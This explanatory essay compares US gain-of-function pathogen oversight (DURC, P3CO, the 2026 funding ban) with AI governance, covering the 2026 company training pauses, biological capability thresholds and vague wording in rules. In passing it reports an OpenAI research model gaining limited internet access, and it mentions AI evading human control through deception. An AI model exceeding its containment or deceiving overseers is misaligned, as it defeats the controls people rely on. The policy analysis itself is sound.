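In 2022, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, drew the opposite lesson from gain-of-function research. Whatever its origin, COVID-19 had shown how much harm a new respiratory virus could do, killing millions of people and costing trillions of dollars, yet governments were still funding research that might create one. They argued that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after that, it would not agree to ban dangerous AI, which is far more profitable and much harder to define.

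The argument depends on gain-of-function research being easier to restrict than AI, and in most respects it is. In 2014 the US government had to restrict only about twenty projects, and nearly all the scientists involved depended on it for money. No large industry was selling the results. A success such as the 2014 pause is therefore only mildly encouraging for AI, although a failure to restrict this research would be a bad sign.

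Other participants objected to resting so much on one case. Governments sometimes fail at an easier task and succeed at a harder one, and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning a small branch of virology would be. One participant pointed out that the US government had already restricted sales of AI training chips to China, a costly and disruptive step, and had done nothing comparable about pathogen research. Another suggested that governments had not found gain-of-function research very threatening to themselves, because the pandemic, though terrible for people, mostly left states at least as powerful as before, whereas advanced AI might weaken them. These replies weaken the prediction, but they don't show that governments would respond well to AI. The chip restrictions, for example, were meant to hold back a rival country, and the US government could want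 that while also wanting to develop AI faster at home.

In *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a contributor considered whether people worried about AI should first campaign for a ban on gain-of-function research. The campaign would teach them how to get a dangerous technology banned or, if it failed, at least which approaches don't work. A clumsy campaign would also do less damage in biology than in AI, where a failed attempt at regulation could put the industry on its guard, or give one political party a reputation as the anti-AI party and push the other into opposing whatever it proposed.

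The contributor, who was unsure about all this, vaguely recalled that leading biosecurity experts saw easier ways to reduce biological risk. That is a serious problem for the plan, because the campaign would need those experts to give up their own priorities to help with somebody else's.

The funding ban of July 2026 is the first real test of both ideas. Taken literally, the pessimists' premise is now out of date, since the government that had funded much of this work has prohibited federal money for it. But the ban came more than six years after the pandemic began, and its reach is limited. The U.S. government wrote that research whose risks clearly outweigh its benefits "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance", but it could only attach conditions to its own money. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*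 noted that an interagency group will explore what to do about privately funded work. Institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight and warned that not doing so may affect their eligibility for funding later, but a company that never intends to apply can ignore the warning. Almost nine years before the ban, Lipsitch had asked for the moratorium to cover private money.

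The pessimists were wrong that such a ban was politically impossible, at least in the United States, but right about how much harder it would be to stop everyone. That difficulty matters more for AI. The 2026 ban did not require passing a law, inspecting private laboratories or persuading other countries, because a government can refuse to fund an experiment without doing any of these. A ban on some kind of frontier AI training would require at least a law and inspections of private laboratories.

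For the same reason, the ban has provided little practice for restricting AI. The people who draft its grant conditions and attestation forms are learning skills that apply to universities with federal grants. Getting Congress to extend the ban to private laboratories would be harder and might teach AI campaigners something, but nobody has done it.

### The company pauses of 2026

The argument about whether AI work can be stopped no longer rests only on analogies, because the two leading American developers paused some of their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models learn from scored attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a later halt to training and evaluating its most capable models, which began on September 20 after a research model gained limited internet access. On November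 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models.

| Pause | Who ordered it | What it covered | How long | What ended it, or will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
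| US funding pause, 2014 | The government, as funder | New federal money for making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | 38 months, against a plan of under 12 | A new review policy |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | The company's decision to restart |
| Anthropic, training | The company | Pretraining of its next model; smaller-scale research continues | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | The company's decision to begin |
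| Anthropic, release | The company | General release of new frontier models | No fixed period | Better filters against misuse |

OpenAI's September pause most resembles the one in 2014, because in both cases a lapse in containment prompted people to stop and reconsider. OpenAI's was better targeted, since it stopped the kind of work in which the problem had occurred, whereas the US government paused flu research partly because of an anthrax accident. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and it has a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 2014 pause took more than three years to produce a review procedure for future proposals.

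Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay. That makes the delay unusual, since accidents preceded the funding pause and the H5N1 moratorium followed a public outcry over completed experiments. People who argue for capability thresholds want developers to stop before anything has gone wrong.

The 2014 funding pause differed from the OpenAI and Anthropic pauses mainly in who had the power to restart the work. In 2014 a funder stopped other people's experiments, and a virologist who disagreed had to persuade an agency head to grant an exemption. The NIH had an interest in research it had chosen to fund, but it was a separate party from the scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to stop and when the reasons no longer applied. The voluntary H5N1 moratorium is a closer biological precedent for their pauses. People who cite the funding pause to support a government moratorium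 on AI are asking for something that neither company's pause has tested.

A company acting alone also cannot stop its competitors, and the pause proposed in the 2023 letter was meant to be public, verifiable and inclusive of all key actors. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay could easily have that small an effect if rivals carry on and Anthropic continues its own smaller experiments. Privately funded and foreign scientists could also continue during the funding pause, but few of them had the money or reason to race ahead on these particular viruses, whereas several well-funded AI companies have strong reasons to race ahead.

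Even so, the company pauses are better evidence than the funding pause of whether organisations with a strong commercial interest in continuing frontier AI work will ever stop it. Virologists in 2014 risked losing grants and time, while OpenAI and Anthropic each risked losing ground to the other. Both companies stopped anyway, OpenAI for eleven days in September and Anthropic for a planned six weeks or more, though the letter had asked for six months.

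## The view that biological lists of concern can be adapted to AI models

Anyone who wants to pause or restrict part of AI development has to specify which part. Biologists and officials have argued for years over which experiments to restrict, and several groups of researchers think AI evaluators should start from their answers. One group has turned the DURC effects into a list of AI capabilities to test for. Others have used the effects to describe the dangers of language models in general, graded biological data by what a model could learn from it, or asked Congress to extend the research rules to computational work. All of these proposals explicitly refer to US dual-use research policy. The biological thresholds in company frameworks resemble that policy in places, but the Frontier Model Forum does not mention DURC or P3CO when it describes them.

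### From dangerous experiments to dangerous capabilities

*Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) lists AI capabilities that would correspond to each of the seven DURC effects. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), also by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, updates the list to match the 2024 US policy. Both papers cite DURC and P3CO. They deal mainly with biological AI models, which learn from data such as DNA sequences and protein structures, though the group also wanted tests for general language models.

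They argue that knowing how a virus spreads can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker, whether the knowledge comes from an experiment or a model. Reviewers of dual-use research had already had to judge information as well as organisms, because they advised on what scientists could safely publish. Biological AI models are meant to do by computer some of the work that laboratories do by trial and error. On this view, reviewers who would worry about an experiment that made a virus more transmissible should also worry about a model that could design the change.

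A dangerous AI capability is further from causing harm than a dangerous organism, but it is harder to contain. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone still has to make a virus that a model has designed, and that the virus may not work. But a developer cannot take back a model after publishing it, whereas a laboratory can lock a virus in a freezer.

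Pannu and colleagues keep the DURC trigger's list of effects but drop its list of agents. They accept that a list of pathogens makes a rule easy to follow and remains useful for controlling access to the organisms. But a list can't include a pathogen that nobody has made yet, and it may give officials a false sense of security. This is a bigger problem for AI than for a laboratory working with known strains, because the main worry about a design model is that it will produce something new. In 2026, the US government made the same choice for experiments.

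The group would first test for capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, or a comparable epidemic in animals or plants. This priority follows the 2024 policy, which gave its strictest review to pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Toxins can kill many people but do not spread from one victim to the next. In the 2024 version, the group also argued that testing models for every possible biological misuse would be infeasible and would hold back too much science.

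They said in 2025 that AI had fully achieved only one of the capabilities on their list, the design of viral variants that escape immunity. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) still knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, although researchers had used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. The list is therefore still mostly a forecast. This isn't a fault, because developers need to write thresholds before a model reaches them.

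### The case for borrowing

Supporters' best reason for starting from the pathogen rules is that the expertise already exists. Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues noted in *AI and biosecurity* (*Science*, 2024) that experts had spent years evaluating proposals for work that might make pathogens more dangerous, and could now apply that experience to AI models. Model developers often lack that experience. Without a common starting point, each company or university would have to decide for itself which biological capabilities are dangerous, under pressure to publish or release quickly. The DURC effects also don't specify a laboratory technique, so they still apply when a computer does part of the work.

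Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that governments require an independent evaluation before certain advanced biological models are released. The requirement would initially cover models trained on biological data with very large amounts of computing power, and models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. Officials would favour openness by default and impose restrictions only if the tests justified them. Bloomfield and colleagues compared this with the rules on research with human subjects and on handling live Ebola virus, which do not rely on scientists' voluntary promises.

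To turn the DURC effects into usable thresholds, evaluators have to build a test for each capability, decide in advance what result would be unacceptable, and attach an action to that result. When Pannu and colleagues surveyed 12 AI developers in March 2024, they found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety thresholds, so they were suggesting content for a kind of document that few developers had published.

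The tests also have to suit the model. A language model can answer a bank of questions, but a model that produces DNA sequences needs a computational task. Neither kind of test proves that a designed virus would behave as predicted. The most convincing evidence that a model can design a more transmissible virus would come from making the virus and measuring how well it spreads, which would be a gain-of-function experiment. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" tests that avoid this, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggested using harmless pathogens as stand-ins. An evaluator using a proxy has to assume that success with something harmless predicts success with something dangerous.

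Pannu and colleagues thought the old categories would not be enough because they would miss risks created by combinations of AI systems. For example, a language model might operate a biological design tool and an automated laboratory, and each part might look acceptable when tested alone.

### Applying DURC to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted the same seven categories for use well beyond biology. They cite DURC as their model throughout, and P3CO as an example of how to divide responsibility among the people involved in risky work. The table compares their version with the biological one.

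| DURC effect | Biological AI capability (Pannu and colleagues) | Language-model version (Grinbaum and Adomaitis) |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful consequences | Designing a pathogen's virulence | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupted immunity or vaccination | Designing viruses that escape existing immunity | Output that outpaces fact-checking, watermarks and moderation |
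| Resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection | Designing resistance to drugs or preventive treatment | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour by digital systems |
| Greater stability, transmissibility or spread | Designing or modelling how a pathogen survives and spreads | Disguised malicious code or intent, and harmful text produced too fast to control |
| Changed host range or tropism | Designing a change in the species a pathogen infects | Lower costs, so that more people can misuse a model |
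| A more susceptible host population | Designing agents that affect particular populations | Society's growing dependence on AI-generated content |
| A recreated extinct agent | Helping to recreate a pathogen, or doing so autonomously | New kinds of harm, and new uses of known attacks |

Each capability in the biological column is an earlier stage of the original effect. The language-model column relies on metaphors, some of which don't fit. For instance, host range concerns which species a pathogen can harm, but the language-model version concerns how many people can cause harm. The language-model entry in the third row concerns the model's own behavior, which is a different kind of problem from a drug that no longer works.

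Grinbaum and Adomaitis anticipated the objection that pathogens exist in nature while people make AI systems. They replied that scientists had also made the H5N1 variants of 2011, which had not existed in nature. This is a fair answer to the objection, but it does not show that the seven categories, which experts wrote for organisms that infect hosts, describe the right dangers in software.

A larger difficulty is their conclusion that all research on powerful generative AI, including language models, should count as DURC. This gives up the selectiveness the NSABB intended by "of concern". If all powerful language models qualify, developers can't use the label to decide which of them need stronger safeguards.

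The difficulty of applying biological categories such as host range to chatbots matters less for Grinbaum and Adomaitis's purposes than it would for someone writing a capability threshold. They did not want to prohibit the research, and they valued the "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) label partly as a political signal that language models affect society as a whole. Their practical recommendations included standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent testers to look for unintended harm, and watermarks on AI-generated text. Developers could adopt all of these without settling how the biological categories apply. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also recognised that DURC's funding-based controls do not reach the leading AI developers.

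### Grading the data that models learn from

In Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the proposed control applies before anyone trains a model. They sort data into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) according to what an AI system could be expected to learn from it:

- BDL-0 is the vast majority of biological data, and would carry no restrictions.
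- BDL-1 covers general patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Data providers would manage access and keep records of it.
- BDL-2 covers traits such as host range and environmental stability in virus families likely to cause pandemics among animals. Users would have to prove their identity.
- BDL-3 covers transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment in virus families likely to infect humans. Users would need approval for what they planned to do.
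- BDL-4 covers changes that make viruses from potential pandemic families more transmissible, virulent or able to evade immunity than known natural strains. Users would go through screening in advance.

For the top two levels, scientists would bring their code to a secure computing system, called a trusted research environment, and could take away only results that had passed a check. The levels' name echoes the biosafety levels of laboratories, as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels do, but Bloomfield and colleagues state that their levels are otherwise unrelated to biosafety levels. They are based on the capabilities of concern that Pannu and colleagues had listed, and so indirectly on DURC.

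Some evidence suggests that data controls would work. When developers left viral data out of the training of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But Evo 2 is openly available, and researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on viruses that infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe the resulting ability to identify immune-evading coronavirus variants as modest. Leaving out dangerous data therefore offers limited protection if anyone else can download the data and train the model on it.

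The proposal would restrict only newly created data, so it would not cover sequences that are already public. It also assumes that models need measurements of what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to acquire the most worrying capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will fare from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, data at the lower levels may be more dangerous than its grade suggests.

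They also drew lessons from what they saw as the faults of DURC, including that it left non-experts to judge whether an outcome was "reasonably anticipated". Yet they define each of their own restricted levels as data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They respond that the levels are a first draft. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective rules naming particular virus families, types of data and quantities.

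That would bring back lists. This is consistent with the view of Pannu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both proposals, that lists are useful for controlling access to things that already exist. A scientist requesting a dataset needs to know whether a rule applies to it, while an evaluator looking for unknown designs needs an open-ended outcome.

Much of the new data at BDL-4 would presumably come from gain-of-function experiments. Since July 2026 the US government has refused to fund the most dangerous of these, so the data would have to come from private or foreign laboratories, or from work the funding ban doesn't cover. The Board's rules would apply to every scientist in the country, whoever paid for the work.

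### Computational research in the US rules

US federal research rules have done little about in silico research, meaning biological research done wholly by computer, including building and using AI models. The government's 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee such work, whatever its funding, if it could produce models that directly enable the design of a new biological agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen. This advice was voluntary and covered research outside the policy's scope. Separate government guidance gave the example of tools that predict which changes would make an enhanced pandemic pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at evading immunity. Researchers could respond to the risks by publishing in full, in part or not at all.

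The 2026 policy replaces that advice with an exemption for purely computational research. The exemption applies even when scientists design novel biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. Federal money could therefore support a design model, whatever its capabilities, if an American university built it alone, but not if the university built it with a listed foreign institution.

Under the same policy, the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reported that a month earlier the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined a call for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national screening policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, anyone receiving federal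 life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and the equipment to make it from certified suppliers, who check customers and sequences. These requirements apply to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to AI developers.

The federal government has concentrated on the point where a digital design becomes physical. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues strongly supported screening at that point but thought it insufficient, because malicious actors might make dangerous sequences undetected. They also wanted the most advanced biological models to be evaluated.

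The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* borrows most literally from existing oversight, recommending that Congress extend federal dual-use research oversight to in silico research and the private sector. It also recommends evaluation standards for AI in biology and a process for deciding which sensitive datasets need controlled access.

Extending the rules would fill the two largest gaps in federal oversight of biological AI, but Congress would have to do more than delete the exemption. The 2026 definition of dangerous gain-of-function research applies to "research with a biological agent", and a computer model is not a biological agent. Congress would need to define dangerous computational work, and a list of capabilities like that of Pannu and colleagues could supply the definition. It would also have to decide whether to extend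 the current ban or only the kind of review that preceded it.

### The "dual-use foundation model"

The phrase "dual-use foundation model" sounds as if it came from DURC. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used it for large, general AI models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition covered models that developers could easily modify to reach that level. It gave three examples of such tasks:

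- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks;
- evading human control through deception.

There is little evidence that the drafters drew on DURC. The definition does not mention it, and two of the three examples are unrelated to biology. The list of interests at risk repeats almost word for word the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. "Dual-use" also has an older meaning in export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. White House officials were preparing the 2024 research policy around the same time, so some of them may have had DURC in mind, but the text can be explained without it.

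The order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. By 2025, developers had built genomic models above the lower threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the duty to report them. As of November 2026, Congress had passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI.

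### Company thresholds and the pathogen rules

The thresholds in company frameworks are closer to the order's phrase about non-experts than to anything in DURC. The Frontier Model Forum collected the biological thresholds of six members in May 2025. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, but the collected thresholds can still be compared with the pathogen rules on four elements.

| Element | DURC policies | P3CO Framework | Company frameworks, May 2025 |
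|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone who might misapply the results, with no skill level given | The researchers who would create, transfer or use the pathogen | Usually someone with little or basic training; some frameworks add experts or state programmes |
| Outcome | One of seven effects on a listed agent, with results that others could misuse | An enhanced pathogen that can spread widely in humans and cause serious disease | Usually a biological weapon that someone can make or deploy |
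| Baseline | The agent before the experiment | The pathogen before enhancement | What the same person could do with other resources |
| Evidence | A judgement about what the research will produce | The funding agency's forecast from a proposal | Several kinds of test on a model |

AI thresholds differ most from the biological lists in the actor they concern. Amazon's threshold concerned a "non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind's a "low-resourced actor", and OpenAI's High threshold a novice with a basic technical background. The experiments covered by DURC require trained scientists and good laboratories. DURC reviewers worried about what less skilled people might do with published results, but they never had to specify how skilled those people were.

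Some companies also had thresholds for helping more capable users, which are closer to the pathogen rules. Microsoft's and OpenAI's Critical thresholds included helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic had a separate threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. OpenAI's Critical level also covered a system that could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement, which the people who wrote the DURC policies had no reason to consider.

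A pathogen normally has to become more dangerous to count under DURC or P3CO, whereas a model can cross a company's threshold by helping a novice obtain a known agent in its natural form. A model that helped a virologist predict how a virus might escape immunity would match one of the DURC effects but might not help a novice. The borrowed categories are therefore most useful for biological design models and for thresholds about experts, and much less useful for thresholds about helping non-experts, on which the companies agree most.

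An evaluator who adopted the list of effects used for dual-use research of concern (DURC) would still need to add a baseline. DURC reviewers could compare an organism with its unmodified form, but an AI evaluator needs to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already find or do. Company evaluators measure that uplift against what was available in a fixed earlier year or, as Amazon did, against what is currently available.

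Pathogen reviewers must forecast what an experiment will do before it begins, while AI evaluators usually have a trained model to test. This should make the evaluators' task easier, but their results depend heavily on what they test. According to Chan and colleagues, a randomised study of 153 people found that language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of digital biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Evaluators could therefore reach opposite conclusions about "significant" uplift depending on which kind of task they weighted more heavily. Today's stronger models may also do better in the laboratory than those of 2025.

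The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several kinds of evidence, including question sets, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and studies comparing how people perform with and without it. As of May 2025, it was still unclear which combination would be enough to decide that a model had crossed a threshold. P3CO reviewers had no fixed standard of proof either, but they could refuse to let an experiment begin.

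### Beyond biology

The pathogen lists can cover only biological dangers, however well evaluators adapt them. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a framework for governments covering four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research and development. The DURC effects supply categories only for the first, so they would not have helped OpenAI decide that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

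Someone could still copy the method by asking specialists in each field to list the outcomes they fear most and agreeing in advance on what should happen when a model can produce one. Cybersecurity specialists could draw on decades of real attacks, but specialists in loss of control would have much less experience of the harm they were trying to prevent.

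## The charge that the definitions were too vague to copy

Critics' complaints about the pathogen rules together make a serious case against copying them for AI, because they give reasons to doubt that the categories worked well enough in biology. A threshold is useful only if people can tell in advance which side of it they are on. The US rules relied on a forecast of what an experiment would produce, and for years nobody defined how likely the outcome had to be. Most of the forecasters were scientists who wanted to do the work and agencies that wanted to fund it. Vague wording also weakened enforcement, because officials can hardly punish a researcher for reading an undefined phrase in a defensible way. These problems arose in an old, well-studied field with no large industry behind it. AI companies have far more money at stake and less experience of measuring danger, so the same kind of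 rule would presumably work even less well for them.

The case draws on critics who disagree with one another. Klotz and Koblentz criticised the P3CO Framework soon after the health department, HHS, adopted it in 2017. They thought its principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the framework's trigger, and the NSABB criticised its definitions. Some virologists thought the board's remedy would make the problem worse. The dispute over NIH's grants to the EcoHealth Alliance was partly about whether an experiment met the definition, though it is usually described as a failure of enforcement.

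Others have extended the complaints to AI. When Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues drew up their grades for AI training data, they faulted DURC for leaving non-experts to judge what was "reasonably anticipated". The LessWrong contributors took the failure to ban gain-of-function research as a bad sign for AI. GAO and the NSABB drew no such conclusion, and Tom Inglesby, a persistent critic of the pathogen rules, has drawn the opposite one. He directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which wants Congress to extend dual-use oversight to computational research, and he co-authored the 2024 *Science* article that proposed mandatory evaluations for some biological models.

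### How reviewers could disagree about "reasonably anticipated"

Under P3CO, the department reviewed only proposals "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the framework contained no standard for interpreting that phrase. It cited a 2016 NSABB report for examples, but those examples only repeated the definition.

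One expert told the auditors that some people could take the phrase to mean that the research was more likely than not to produce such a pathogen, while others could take it to mean that the research was certain to. Suppose two reviewers agree that an experiment has a 60% chance of producing such a pathogen. The proposal would go to the department under the first reading but stay with the funding agency under the second, and neither reviewer would be misreading the rule.

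Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Those at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told GAO that the definition allowed subjective interpretation and that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined and adequate. But NIH's infectious disease institute, which does most of the agency's work with these pathogens, had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of inclusion. GAO took this as a sign that the criteria weren't clear enough, which seems right, because staff need such guidance only when they can't be sure whether the criteria apply.

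GAO consulted only ten experts and did not treat them as representative, but its main finding doesn't depend on them. Anyone can check the framework and see that it lacks a definition.

By September 2022, after almost five years, the department had reviewed three proposals, all for influenza research and all from that one institute. Three may have been the right number, but nobody could check, because HHS had not written the standard needed to count the proposals that agencies should have referred. Besides allowing inconsistent decisions, the vagueness made it very hard for outsiders to tell whether the rule was working.

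GAO recommended that HHS write a standard, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), HHS had not written one by December 2025, although federal departments had by then carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations GAO had made on pathogen research over a decade. The White House did define the phrase in its 2024 policy, using a test of non-trivial likelihood.

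The phrase "reasonably anticipated" could be made workable. Inglesby, Cicero and colleagues pointed out in *Response to OSTP RFI on Policies for Oversight of DURC and P3CO* that HHS had used the same words in its rules on protecting electronic health records, and had published guidance to help the organisations concerned identify and document "reasonably anticipated" threats. The signatories, who included Marc Lipsitch, wanted similar help for pathogen researchers, with examples of projects on both sides of the line and anonymised accounts of past reviews. Courts also apply vague words such as "reasonable", but their published judgments gradually establish what the words mean, whereas the P3CO reviewers had three cases and released almost nothing about them.

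### Too narrow, and hard to predict

Nine days after GAO's report, the NSABB voted on a different criticism. NSABB (2023) found the P3CO definitions too narrow, because reviewers looking for pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent might overlook other work that could lead to a pandemic. As Zimmer and Mueller (2023) wrote in *The New York Times*, the COVID-19 coronavirus killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected and still caused a global catastrophe. A reviewer who took "highly virulent" literally might have let through an experiment likely to produce a virus with the same traits.

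The board proposed to cover pathogens that were "moderately or highly" transmissible "and/or" virulent, if they were also likely to pose a severe threat to public health, health systems or national security. It also wanted to delete "directly misapplied" from the definition of DURC, because those words might exclude research that was dangerous in some other way. These changes would have widened the rules without making them much more precise, since applying "moderately" and "severe" would take as much judgement as applying "highly" did.

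The members present approved the report unanimously, with modifications, but NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) record several doubts. Mark Denison, a board member, warned that the new scope might be too broad and that the draft had no quick way to exclude harmless work. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, said it is difficult to predict how a virus will spread among humans. Gigi Gronvall, of the Johns Hopkins center, said the expectation of transmissibility was too subjective and presupposed an unrealistic amount of knowledge. Inglesby, her director, had welcomed the new definition at the same meeting.

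Gronvall and Lakdawala's objection was more basic than GAO's. HHS could have answered GAO by specifying a threshold probability. But however clear the standard, reviewers can't look up the probability for a virus that doesn't exist yet, so two of them could still disagree about whether it meets the threshold. The board more or less accepted this when it found that identifying DURC means relying on the best information available and "entails uncertainty".

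That difficulty affects any rule that applies before a danger exists, including every AI threshold, so it is a poor reason to single out the pathogen rules. It does give rule-makers a reason to decide in advance what happens in doubtful cases. The board itself found that the DURC policies appeared to have achieved their original purpose, although they covered only a small fraction of life sciences research.

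### The Boston University virus

A dispute in October 2022 shows how much could depend on an undefined term. Researchers at Boston University had posted a study of a hybrid coronavirus, or chimera, that combined parts of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant. In mice of an unusually vulnerable kind, the hybrid killed 80% of those infected, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. After newspapers reported the 80% figure, the university and federal officials disagreed about whether the researchers should have consulted the government first.

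The university argued that the work had not made the virus more dangerous, because the hybrid was less lethal than the original strain. It also said its own biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the research. University officials said the federal rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The researchers had acknowledged NIH grants in their paper, but the university said these had paid only for tools and platforms used in the work.

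An official at NIH's infectious disease institute told the news site STAT that the researchers should have discussed their plans with the institute first, so it could decide whether to refer the work to the department. NIH said it was looking into whether the P3CO Framework applied.

The argument about lethality depended on the choice of baseline. P3CO defined an enhanced pathogen as one that results from making "a pathogen" more transmissible or virulent, which is clear enough when a laboratory modifies a single virus. But the hybrid had two parent viruses, and it was much deadlier to the mice than one and somewhat less deadly than the other, so each side could cite a real comparison.

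The mouse deaths were also weaker evidence than they seemed. P3CO applied to what the researchers could reasonably have anticipated before the experiment, so the result, whether harmless or alarming, could not prove whether they had a duty to ask. Deaths in vulnerable mice are also weak evidence of how a virus would spread among people, which was half of the definition.

The episode had not produced an agreed reading of the rule by the time *Nature* published the study in January 2023. That month, GAO reported that HHS still had no standard for "reasonably anticipated", and the NSABB recommended equivalent oversight regardless of who funded the research.

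Under the 2026 policy, Boston University would have to assess a study like this one, and report it if it met either definition, even if the university had paid for all of it, because it takes federal funds for life sciences. But the policy leaves the baseline unclear. The first of the seven outcomes is "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent", and the policy does not specify which agent that is when a laboratory makes one virus from two.

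### Whether the 2026 wording is clearer

The U.S. government presents the new policy as "a single, clear standard". The claim is fair for the decision to review a project. The policy uses the 2024 test of non-trivial likelihood, so the two reviewers who agreed on a 60% chance would now both have to conclude that the project needed at least a review.

The ban depends on the undefined phrase "substantial risk", so people could still disagree about whether the government may fund a project. In 2017, the choice between two readings determined whether a project got an extra review, but in 2026 it may determine whether the project can receive federal funding at all. The penalties make this worse, because the U.S. government can revoke a researcher's funding for failure to "recognize and report" dangerous research that nobody had anticipated. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the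 attestations in which researchers say their work is not covered. Strict enforcement might make researchers careful, but it won't clarify which work the ban covers.

Lipsitch, by then at Stanford, told Sara Reardon of *Science* that the possible ways of implementing the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (July 29, 2026, excerpted by SEJ). Either could happen because the policy does not define "substantial risk". If agencies take the phrase to mean near certainty, the ban will stop little beyond experiments that openly aim for a dangerous result. If they take it to mean anything clearly above a non-trivial chance, the ban will cover most of the research that the policy supposedly allows after review.

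Lipsitch told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the NSABB's first draft made "some important advances" but left a lot unaddressed. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). The executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement and defined dangerous research in words that several experts considered vague and overly broad, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

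The wording of rules based on outcomes can improve, though it can also get worse again. The improvement is evidence that such rules don't have to be hopelessly vague. It doesn't show that clearer wording leads to consistent decisions, because the president ordered a replacement for the version Lipsitch liked best before agencies had to apply it. The agencies could still define "substantial risk" in their guidance, and a few worked examples would probably help researchers more than adding another adjective to the definition.

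### The same fault in AI thresholds

The word "significantly" in Anthropic's current biological threshold has the same weakness as "reasonably anticipated". Two evaluators could accept all of a model's test results and still disagree about whether it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. One might require that many more novices complete a dangerous task, while the other might accept a few completing it sooner. "Basic technical backgrounds" could also describe someone with one year of university biology or someone with a degree. "Meaningful" and "material", which other developers have used, are no more precise.

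Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without having determined that the model had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people using only the internet. Even this fairly precise result doesn't settle whether the help was significant.

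A critic can fairly say that the threshold failed at its main purpose, which was to make clear to everyone when stronger safeguards were due, because when the time came Anthropic itself didn't know. Anthropic had the safeguards in place anyway. It had put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe enough, so its own uncertainty was a reason to act. NIH's infectious disease institute had used the same remedy when it told its staff to err on the side of inclusion. P3CO itself had no such instruction, and a funding agency that could not decide was free to keep the proposal rather than refer it for review.

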